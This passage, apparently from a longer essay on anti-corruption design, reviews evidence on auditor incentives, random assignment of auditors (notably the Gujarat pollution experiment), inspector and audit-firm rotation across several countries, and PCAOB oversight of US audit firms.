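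Most of the missing money stayed missing even though every project in the group faced an audit. Bribed auditors, weak punishments or a lack of proof could explain this, and the experiment does not separate them. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests some of the corruption changed form. Olken also tried inviting more villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the money. On average this had little effect, which counts against relying on the public alone.

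In Brazil, a federal agency has used public lotteries to choose municipalities for audits of how they spend federal money. The lottery picked some places more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare municipalities that had already been audited with others facing their first audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. The lottery makes it unlikely that the previously audited places were more honest to begin with.

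Avis and colleagues also modelled why politicians changed their behaviour, and estimated that most of the reduction in corruption came from a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. This fits poorly with Hurwicz's hope that voters can act as the last guardians, although publicity and the courts may well reinforce each other.

Both studies support having a reasonably independent authority at the top. Neither varied the auditors' honesty or added another layer above them, so the claim that a corrupt superior halves the penalty remains a prediction of the models. In both countries, the auditors also visited the officials who spent the money, not lower-level inspectors who had already approved the accounts.

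## What happens when the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor?

In Indonesia and Brazil, the government chose the auditors. The auditee-pays model is usual for company accounts, credit ratings and factories' pollution audits. Under this model, an auditor may write a lenient report without taking or even discussing a bribe.

### How leniency pays without a bribe

Suppose a company in the running example pays its auditor a fee that leaves a profit of 10 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, keeping the client for good is worth 200. The auditor then finds a one-off violation. If the auditor reports it, the company pays the fine of 100 and hires another auditor next year. If the auditor files a clean report instead, there is a one-in-ten chance that the violation is exposed, in which case the auditor loses the client and pays the penalty of 200. An honest report therefore earns the auditor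 nothing more from this client, while a clean report has an expected value of 160 (0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 200). The chance of exposure would have to rise to one in two for the two reports to be worth the same to the auditor.

Unlike a secret bribe, this arrangement needs little trust, because the company can see each report before it decides whether to renew the contract.

Companies can also shop for a lenient auditor, which works even if every auditor is honest. Suppose 30% of auditors would sincerely accept a doubtful valuation. A company assigned an auditor at random has a 30% chance of getting a clean report. If it can sound out four auditors before hiring one, it has a 76% chance of finding at least one who accepts the valuation. Accommodating auditors also win more of the work over time, so the market can become more lenient without any auditor changing their mind.

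Small businesses that test vehicles face the same pressure. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, where motorists choose the garage that tests their car. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages also seem to have used leniency to win customers. Areas with many garages may differ in other ways, so the higher pass rates alone would be weak evidence, but the lost customers are fairly direct evidence that motorists shop for a garage that will pass them.

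State rules restricted what the garages could charge, and Bennett and colleagues argue that competition encourages this kind of misconduct, especially when firms can't compete on price. A reform that fixes the audit fee but still lets the client choose the auditor could therefore encourage leniency, because it is one of the few things auditors have left to compete on.

### When reputation protects honesty

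Defenders of the auditee-pays model usually argue that an auditor's reports soon become worthless if it passes everyone, because investors will ignore them. They add that a company with good accounts will pay more for an auditor whom people believe.

This works only if readers of the reports can tell good auditors from bad ones and act on the difference. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model a market where they often can't. A borrower sees a proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and the rating agency earns its fee only if the borrower buys. An agency that gives a bad investment a good rating damages its reputation if the investment fails. Some investors allow for the agency's incentives, while others take the rating at face value.

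Suppose a rating agency earns a fee of 10 if it inflates a rating, but loses future business worth 200 if the investment then fails. Inflating the rating is profitable whenever the chance of failure is below 5%. In a boom, when perhaps 3% of such investments fail, the agency gains 10 against an expected loss of 6. In a slump, with a failure rate of 10%, the expected loss is 20, so the agency prefers to be honest. Bolton and colleagues find that inflated ratings are more likely in booms and when more investors are trusting, which is also when an inflated rating can do the most harm.

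Adding a second rating agency can make the market less efficient, because a borrower can get ratings from both and publish only the better one. Bolton and colleagues suggest making borrowers pay before they see the rating, and publishing every rating. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies on upfront payment. Upfront payment stops a borrower from withholding this year's fee, but the borrower can still take next year's business to another agency.

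Some evidence suggests that the size of the account matters. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the borrowers and one by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

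Reputation is an even weaker check on auditors when the law requires a report and any certified auditor can provide it. The client then just needs a document to file, and has little reason to pay extra for one that people believe.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues studied such a market in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. 3ie, which funded the experiment, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that farmers there went to court in 1995 over factory waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered highly polluting plants to get a yearly audit from a private firm, on top of the state pollution board's own inspections. The plants hired and paid the auditors.

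The scheme's rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the board's review of the reports was mostly a formality. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors probably never took the measurements, since sampling the waste water is a needless expense if the auditor and the plant already know what the report will say.

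The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
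- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced backchecks, typically within a couple of weeks. These colleges were certified for a different class of plants, so they never competed for the same clients.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

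Late in the second year, the same colleges took readings at some of the plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two sets of readings for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler stacks. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Particulate readings | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: above the limit | 7% | 59% |
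| Old system: just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system: just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

The backchecks found no cluster just below the limit, as there would have been if plants had carefully aimed for it. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, presumably because reporting a default figure cost less than taking a measurement.

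Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported plants as compliant less often under the new system than under the old one. This rules out the explanation that the new system only attracted more honest firms.

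Plants under the new system also polluted less than comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, reports a 28% reduction across air and water pollutants combined. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could easily be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the average. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only marginally significant.

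The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but usually not by enough to comply. This is probably because honest audits deter plants only if the regulator acts on them, and the board was much more likely to penalize large violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

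About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the dirtiest plants under the old system were among those that didn't file. If so, even an honest auditor would have had nothing to report on them.

### Which part of the package worked?

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so comparing these plants with the others can measure only the combined effect. Testing each change separately would have required more plants than the two regions had. The researchers might not have learned much from it anyway, because the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee without doing better work, or share it with the plant. With backchecks alone, the auditor would still need to please the client, and random assignment at the old fee would have sent auditors to do work that the fee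 didn't cover.

The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated from that of the other three parts because the bonus began only in the second year. Auditors in the new system were already reporting higher pollution in the first season of the first year, so the other three parts had an effect without it. Their readings then drifted down, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, their readings jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system.

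Dirtier plants probably did not cause the rise in reported pollution, because the rise was sudden and readings under the old system stayed flat. The bonus is the most likely cause, but the researchers did not assign its timing at random. When they introduced the bonus, they explained it by showing each auditor how the formula scored the first year's readings. Learning that someone was comparing the numbers may have mattered as much as the money.

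Backchecks may also have had an effect of their own. When an audit firm had recently been backchecked during the final round, its readings at plants under the old system became more accurate. The firm seems to have realised that the colleges might check those plants too.

The higher fee probably contributed less than it appears to, mainly by making honest audits affordable. It was 21,000 rupees above the old price, but an audit firm that had been inventing its readings would have had to spend about 26,000 more to take real ones. The average auditor therefore had little extra profit to lose, so Becker and Stigler's remedy of paying inspectors so well that they won't risk their jobs explains little of the result.

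Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They admit that these figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leave out part of the plants' clean-up costs.

### What happened to the reform

The pollution board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but the High Court had created the old one and had to agree to the change, which it did only in 2015. The board then introduced two parts of the new system across the state. Software assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fee set in advance.

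The board had approved backchecks too, but as of 2019 it had not introduced them. Officials read the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the board lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors influenced it. Staff were scarce, since the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018.

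Auditors in Gujarat no longer need to please a client to get next year's work, but without backchecks they have little to fear from inventing readings. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, lists mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the audit reports calculated a plant's total air emissions, and five of those did so incorrectly. The board had not raised the missing totals with the auditors.

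The state government replied that legal limits apply to concentrations, so a missing total isn't necessarily a breach. The 26 plants also included refineries and power stations, which are unlike the smaller plants in the experiment. The review therefore can't show how much of the original improvement has lasted, though it suggests that nobody was checking the auditors very closely.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but did not adopt them. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that assign auditors to projects at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. The designated agency's listed duties include monitoring auditors but do not specifically mention repeating their measurements. Another clause lets auditors take work assigned by a project's own developer, and it is unclear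 how this fits with random assignment.

The rules also do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, as Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* notes. In March 2026, the government named an agency to run the scheme. The application forms for auditors were still to come, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*.

### Random assignment in Italy

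Italy is a useful comparison because it changed who chooses the auditor and much less else. Outside auditors review the budgets and accounts of Italian municipalities. Until a reform passed in 2011, local politicians chose these auditors. The state now draws names at random from regional lists of qualified professionals, but the municipality still pays.

Silvia Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022) compares how municipalities' finances changed after they received a randomly drawn auditor with how finances changed in municipalities still waiting for one. This comparison was possible because municipalities switched at different times, as their existing auditors' terms ran out. Random assignment raised net budget surpluses by about 9% and debt repayments by about 8%.

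These effects are large for a reform that changed who picks the auditor but added no accuracy bonus or central pool of fees. They suggest that taking away the choice of auditor may matter more than taking away the payment. The evidence is less direct than in Gujarat, however, because Vannutelli measures municipal finances and has no equivalent of the backchecks to show what an honest auditor would have reported. A bigger surplus may also mean higher taxes or fewer services, so it doesn't necessarily benefit residents.

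The reform was not entirely secure either. In 2019 Italy gave councils that have a panel of auditors the right to choose its chair.

### Are assigned auditors worse at the job?

A common objection to assigning auditors is that a company knows its own business and can find an auditor who understands it. A random draw may send a bank specialist to a mining company. The new auditor also has to learn the client's systems, and may miss things that an auditor who already knew them would have noticed.

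The Gujarat results are only partly reassuring for financial auditing. The auditors came from the same pool of certified firms under both systems, and their reports improved as soon as their incentives improved. But they were taking standard measurements that any trained team could take. Auditing a multinational's accounts requires far more judgement, and Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments should probably last longer than a year where an auditor has to invest in learning a client's books.

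The random draw doesn't have to include every auditor. Gujarat allocated plants according to how many certified teams each audit firm had, and Italy sorts its auditors by experience so that larger municipalities draw from more experienced people. A regulator could likewise sort auditors by industry. Random assignment is harder to use when only two or three firms can do the work, because a draw among them changes little and each may already have business with the client.

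The objection about diligence is harder to answer. An auditor with a guaranteed client and a flat fee has no reason to do more than the minimum, because a good reputation no longer brings in work. Even in Gujarat's old market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Random assignment at a single price removes that reward along with the much larger reward for leniency.

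Backchecks and accuracy bonuses can restore some of the auditor's incentive to report accurately, and a regulator could also send more work to auditors whose readings hold up. All of these need a second measurement to compare with the first, which is easy enough to get for waste water but not for a disputed valuation. The people doing the backchecks may also eventually collude with the auditors, as Duflo and colleagues warn.

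Longer assignments would help auditors develop expertise, but they also give auditors and clients time to build the kind of relationship that sustains a secret bargain.

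## Does rotating inspectors and auditors break collusion?

Rotation limits how long inspectors deal with the same company or person they inspect. Some governments move customs and tax officials between offices every few years, and many countries make companies change their audit firm or the partner who leads the audit. The case for rotation follows from Tirole's point that secret bargains often hold only because the parties want to deal with each other again.

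### Why collusion needs a future

In the running example, a violator who bribes the inspector loses 72.5 instead of 100, so each deal is worth 27.5 to the violator. If the inspector files the clean report before the bribe is paid, the violator could refuse to pay and save 57.5, but the inspector would never deal with that violator again.

To generalise, let *v* be the value of the corrupt relationship per year and *g* the one-time gain from cheating the partner. The discount factor δ is the value today of 1 received next year, and ρ is the chance that rotation separates the pair before then. A deal next year is worth *x* times *v* today, where *x* = δ(1 − ρ), a deal the year after is worth *x*² times *v*, and so on. Adding these up, collusion lasts only if

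*g* ≤ *v* · *x*/(1 − *x*).

With δ = 0.9 and no rotation, the future of the relationship is worth 9*v*. If *g* is 2*v*, the pair can therefore trust each other. Their deal fails once ρ exceeds about 0.26, meaning they spend less than four years together on average.

The violator's temptation of 57.5 is slightly more than twice 27.5, so the limit on ρ in the running example is about 0.25. If the violator pays in advance instead, only the inspector can cheat. An inspector who takes the 57.5 and reports the violation anyway also earns the reward of 10, and ends up 30 better off than one who keeps the bargain. Each deal is worth 27.5 to the inspector too, so collusion now survives until ρ reaches 0.42. A principal has to assume that colluders will choose payment in advance, and would need to replace inspectors about every two years.

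These figures assume a deal every year. If the inspector finds a violation only every second year, a rotation rate of 0.24 is enough.

Some bribes work even when the two sides don't expect to deal with each other again. A driver can hand an officer cash just as the officer puts the notebook away, and cities have bribed members of the International Olympic Committee over a single choice of venue.

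### Small pools and lost knowledge

The condition assumes that colluders never meet again after rotation, but they may. Suppose the principal draws a new inspector at random every year from a pool of four. A given pair then meets in a quarter of future years on average, so the relationship is worth 9*v*/4, or 2.25*v*. That is more than the 2*v* either could gain by cheating, so collusion survives even though the principal rotates as fast as possible. With five inspectors, collusion fails because the relationship is worth only 1.8*v*.

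Reputations can have the same effect in a large pool. If three-quarters of an inspector's future clients would hear about a broken promise, an inspector who cheats one client loses most future bribes. Collusion then survives even if every client is new.

Rotation also loses what the inspector has learned about the inspectee. Suppose an experienced inspector always finds a violation, and a newcomer finds it six times in ten. To deter a violation worth 20, an honest newcomer has to inspect a third of the time, while the experienced inspector in the running example, who takes bribes, has to inspect only 28% of the time. Rotation therefore requires more inspections in the newcomer's first year than keeping the corrupt inspector would.

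### Staff rotation in the laboratory

In June 1998, the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts at risk of corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, which a journal published in 2004, Abbink (1999) tested the idea in an experiment with students in Bonn.

In each of 30 rounds, a player in the role of a firm could offer an official a bribe of one to nine talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost 2 talers, and a bribe tripled in value if the official accepted it. Accepting also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned and have to stop playing. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the other 16 people in the session.

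If the firm paid a bribe of 6 and the official manipulated the decision, each ended up with 48. But an official who took the bribe and decided honestly ended up with 54, so the firm had to trust the official, as a briber usually does.

Under rotation, the computer randomly re-paired firms and officials every round. Abbink compared this with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with the same rules. With rotation, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of manipulated decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials were less likely to return the favour after accepting a bribe, but they did not turn bribes down more often.

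The effect is large, but the experimental conditions were nearly ideal for rotation. Each firm met only three officials, which would be a dangerously small pool in practice, but the players didn't know the pool was so small and couldn't recognise each other. Abbink acknowledges that the design also left out the costs of rotation, such as training.

The results fit the repeated-game condition only loosely. Fixed pairs often colluded even though everyone knew the game would end after round 30. This counts against the theoretical argument that any known end date prevents collusion from the start. According to that argument, a selfish official has no reason to return a favour in the last round, so a firm should not offer a bribe then. That removes the official's reason to return a favour in round 29, and so on back to the first round. Some officials also returned favours to strangers, so rotation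 did not eliminate bribery.

Later experiments agree more on how rotation affects officials than on how it affects firms. In Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to reciprocate a bribe when they dealt with strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) removed the firm's uncertainty by using officials who had committed to reciprocating. Rotation then had no effect on the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

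### Moving real officials

Field evidence is harder to get, according to Abbink, because corruption is hard to measure before and after a reform, and because governments usually introduce rotation after a scandal, when everyone is being more careful anyway.

Customs services are among the most enthusiastic users of rotation, and several move officials between offices at regular intervals. U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre, reports estimates that corruption costs certain developing countries 30% or more of their customs revenue.

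*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023), a study of Madagascar's main port, suggests that random assignment can be manipulated. Under the official rules, a computer assigned each import declaration to an inspector at random, so importers should not have known whom they would face. But certain declarations reached certain inspectors too often for this to be chance. Those declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and reported less fraud. When an outside party took over the assignments, the people involved found a new way to manipulate them. Random assignment worked better in Gujarat and Italy, but it always depends on whoever runs it.

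Officials can also sell transfers. In a 1982 study of canal irrigation in South India, Robert Wade described engineers who paid their superiors and politicians for transfers to lucrative posts, then took bribes to recover the money. Frequent rotation creates more transfers to sell, and an engineer with only two years in a post has to collect bribes quickly.

### Changing the partner or the firm

In auditing, rotation can mean that the audit firm keeps the client but assigns a new lead partner, the person who runs the audit, or that the company has to hire another firm.

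In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals, requires a company's lead and reviewing audit partners to step down after five years and stay away for another five. The audit firm itself can stay indefinitely. General Electric, for example, used KPMG and its predecessors from 1909 until 2020.

A 2014 European Union regulation requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their lead audit partner after at most seven years and their audit firm after at most ten. Member states can extend the firm's limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The rule has applied since June 2016.

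The difference matters because fees go to the firm. In the earlier auditee-pays example, a client brings in a profit of 10 a year, and the auditor gains 160 by filing a false clean report instead of reporting the violation and losing the client. The table shows how limiting the firm's tenure changes that gain.

| Years of fees still to come | Value of those fees | Gain from a false clean report |
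|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 160 |
| 19 (first year of a 20-year limit) | 121 | 89 |
| 9 (first year of a 10-year limit) | 71 | 44 |
| 3 | 27 | 5 |
| 2 | 19 | −3 |

A ten-year limit removes most of the gain, but the auditor still prefers to lie until only two years of fees remain. Replacing the partner can break up a friendship, and it matters if the partner's own pay depends on the client, but the firm stays on the top row, with as much to lose as before.

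Rotation also brings in someone who may discover what the last auditor hid, so it works as a delayed backcheck. If the next firm has a one-in-five chance of finding and reporting an old violation, the auditor in this example turns honest when about five years of fees remain, instead of two. A new partner from the same firm has less reason to report what a colleague missed, because their own firm would pay the penalty.

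### Two failed attempts to rotate firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US audit firms, asked for comments on mandatory firm rotation in August 2011. Companies and audit firms overwhelmingly opposed it, arguing that new auditors cost more and miss more. On cost, they could cite a 2003 congressional study in which large audit firms estimated that the first year of an audit would cost at least 20% more than later years. The firms had an interest in a high estimate, though it is not implausible. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the idea in 2014.

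South Africa's audit regulator issued a rule in 2017 that would have required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, starting in April 2023. In May 2023 the Supreme Court of Appeal set the rule aside because Parliament had never given the regulator the power to make it. The judgment did not settle whether rotation works. Many companies had already changed firms by then, and the Companies Act's separate five-year limit on individual auditors still stands.

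### What happens when partners change

The most direct evidence that partner rotation helps comes from China. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses data on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to a company's draft accounts. Outsiders normally see only the final accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year.

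The increase in the departing partner's last year is the more interesting result. A newcomer may correct more because they have a fresh view or interpret the rules differently. The departing partner had no fresh view but probably knew that a successor would soon read the files.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found much less in the United States. They used the PCAOB's confidential data for 2008 to 2014. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the sample had 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes. On average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and a new partner's fresh look brought little benefit.

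Rotation changed how audit firms worked. Fees fell and hours rose after a new partner took over, and both changes reversed over the partner's term. Firms seem to have absorbed much of the cost of learning the client's business. They also used "shadowing", in which the next partner starts following the audit before the handover. Changing several team members at once was more disruptive, but also more likely to affect quality.

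Having the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one is a sensible way to preserve knowledge, but it may make rotation less effective against collusion, because the outgoing partner can introduce the successor to the client and pass on how they have always treated a doubtful item. CUHK Business School raises a similar doubt about China, where incoming and outgoing partners often have close ties and the successor may be reluctant to embarrass a friend.

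### What happens when firms change

Italy is the best place to study audit firm rotation because it has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. For most of that time, a firm could serve at most three consecutive terms of three years each.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016) found that auditors were more conservative in their last term than in the first two. This roughly matches the fee example, since an auditor in its last term has at most two more years of fees left and cannot be reappointed.

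Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that reported earnings were of lower quality in an auditor's first three years than later in its tenure. Incoming audit firms charged about 16% less than normal in their first year while working about 17% more hours, but their later fees more than made up for the discount. Outgoing firms charged about 7% more than normal in their final year without working longer.

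Together, the two studies suggest that firm rotation makes auditors more independent before they leave, but less competent when they start with a new client. The balance depends on the length of the term. A shorter limit reduces the future fees an auditor can expect from a client, but it puts companies through the learning period more often. With a nine-year limit, about a third of all audits fall into this weaker early period, and with a five-year limit more than half would.

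### Korea's regulator picks every third auditor

South Korea combines rotation with independent appointment. Parliament changed the law in 2017 after a large accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding, and the first designations covered the 2020 financial year. Asia Business Daily's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral* explains that a listed company freely appoints its auditor for six consecutive years, after which the financial authorities choose one for it. The designated auditor serves for three years, and the company still pays the auditor's fees.

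The fee example suggests that this design should deter collusion quite well. A newly appointed auditor has at most five more years of fees before the regulator intervenes, and the company can't choose a friendly successor to inherit the files. An auditor who expects a one-in-five chance of being exposed by the successor would be honest from the first year.

For the 2026 financial year, regulators notified 1,230 companies of their designated auditors, according to Asia Business Daily's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies*. Only 506 of the designations were periodic. The other 724 were discretionary, a type regulators can use after events such as embezzlement by a company's officers.

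Companies have complained from the start. Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies* reports that in meetings with the regulator in 2022, they claimed that audits had hardly improved, that old and new auditors disagreed, and that the new ones made unreasonable demands for documents. Foreign investment banks, Korean pension funds and rating agencies were more positive. The disagreements between auditors are ambiguous evidence, because they could arise either from a new auditor's inexperience or from a good auditor finding something that the last one let pass.

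The government has since offered exemptions to well-run companies. A company that scores at least 800 out of 1,000 on criteria such as the accounting expertise of its audit committee can put off designation for three years. Asia Business Daily's *'Periodic Designation System' Grace Period Criteria Revealed* reported in December 2024 that 35 to 40 companies were likely to pass, but regulators approved only three companies in September 2025. The exemption rewards companies for strengthening their own oversight, but it relies on the regulator to tell whether a company is well governed or only looks that way in its documents.

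From 2027, regulators will review periodic designation from scratch, according to Edaily's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026). Audit fees have risen sharply, but studies have not confirmed that audit quality has improved. There is also concern that auditors will undercut each other to win clients back when designation ends. The Financial Services Commission has begun to examine audits that firms took on for low fees.

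That concern suggests a weakness in alternating between the two systems. An auditor chosen by the regulator may do careful work for three years, but the company can then hire whoever will cause the least trouble for the lowest fee during the six years before the regulator designates another.

Korea also has a small pool of auditors, because few firms can audit its largest companies. Asia Business Daily reports that draft rules announced in July 2026 would let mid-sized firms with high audit quality do so. If the new entrants are capable, the same auditor and company would be less likely to meet again, and the regulator would have a more meaningful choice of auditor.

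### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare. Older studies often looked at companies that chose to change auditors. Carcello and Nagy (2004), for example, found that fraudulent reporting in the United States was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's tenure. Opponents of rotation cite this finding, but companies with something to hide may change auditors because the old one objected. A rule that forces every company to change would not have the same effect.

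Studies of mandatory rotation avoid that problem, but they usually compare years just before or after a change of partner with other years under the same rule. If partners are more careful throughout their five years because they know a successor is coming, audits improve in every year and the comparison misses the effect. Gipper and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against shortening the US term, but much weaker evidence that abolishing the limit would be harmless.

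Averages can also hide an effect on collusion, which is presumably rare among large US companies. Suppose one audit in 50 involves a corrupt or overly friendly relationship, and a new partner ends half of these. Only about 24 of the 2,385 partner changes would then improve the audit, while all of them would require the new partner to spend time learning about the company. Rotation might still be worthwhile if one of those 24 changes prevented a fraud on the scale of Enron, but no study of average quality could detect that benefit.

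The studies also measure audit quality differently. Audit adjustments record the auditor's corrections to the client's accounts, whereas most studies rely on accruals, the part of reported profit that does not match cash received or paid. Unusual accruals may indicate manipulation or just an unusual year. This difference in measures could explain part of the gap between the Chinese results and the rest, but the countries also differ. Careless American partners already face the threat of lawsuits and PCAOB inspections, so rotation has less to add there.

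The Korean reform that introduced designation also set standard hours for audits, which would raise fees no matter how auditors were appointed. Comparing companies just above and below the score of 800 might separate the effect of designation from that of the other changes made at the same time, but three exempt companies are far too few.

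## Has public oversight of audit firms improved audits?

American audit partners already answered to an outside inspector during the years the rotation studies cover. Since 2002, a public body supervised by a government agency has inspected the firms that audit US-listed companies. This is probably the largest working example of hierarchical inspection, and researchers have had two decades to study it.

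### Enron and the end of self-regulation

Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed each other's quality controls under a scheme that the profession ran and paid for. Large firms reviewed one another every three years, and none ever failed a review. The scheme resembled Hurwicz's circle of guards, but the firms had little reason to report each other's faults, since a firm that wrote a harsh review could expect one in return.

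The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Around the time of the collapse, Deloitte reviewed Andersen's quality controls and passed them. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had long since stopped auditing.

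In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis says that critics at the time blamed Andersen's structure as well as its fees. Local offices had become more independent and partners had stronger personal financial incentives, so head office could not enforce its standards. Even when people at the firm knew the right accounting answer, it did not always prevail.

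Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, oversees the PCAOB, which inspects the firms that audit companies. The SEC appoints the board's five members and can overturn its sanctions. Exactly two members must be certified accountants, so the profession can't hold a majority.

The PCAOB's money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies and broker-dealers. CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) points out that Congress provides none of it. Companies therefore pay for both their own auditor and the board that inspects it, but they can't choose the inspector or withhold the fee. The SEC, however, can cut the board's budget. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes months of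 guidance, drafts and meetings before approval, then quarterly updates on how the board is doing.

### How an inspection works

More than 1,600 audit firms around the world are registered with the board, according to PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Inspectors visit firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years, with a few exceptions. PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* sets out the steps:

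1. The inspectors choose which completed audits to examine, partly by risk and partly at random. They concentrate on the most difficult areas of each audit, and the firm has no say in the choice.
2. They read the work papers, which are the auditors' record of what they tested and concluded, and interview the audit team.
3. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still have doubts, they send a written comment and the firm can reply.
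4. The board publishes a report. Part I lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, along with other breaches of the standards and of the rules on independence. It identifies each company only by a letter and usually an industry.
5. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls go into Part II. The law keeps this part private if the firm fixes the faults to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

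Inspectors can refer serious cases to the board's enforcement staff or to the SEC. The board can fine or censure a firm, bar individuals from the work, and revoke a firm's registration, which would stop it from auditing US-listed companies. Its disciplinary hearings are normally private.

Keeping Part II private gives firms a strong reason to fix their faults quickly. It also prevents investors and audit committees from seeing the most general criticisms of a firm for at least a year, and they may never see them.

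In the Gujarat backchecks, engineers measured the pollution again. PCAOB inspectors instead review the auditor's file and whatever the company has published, without direct access to the company's managers or books. They are good at catching an auditor who skipped the work, but an auditor and a company that prepared a consistent false file together would be harder to catch.

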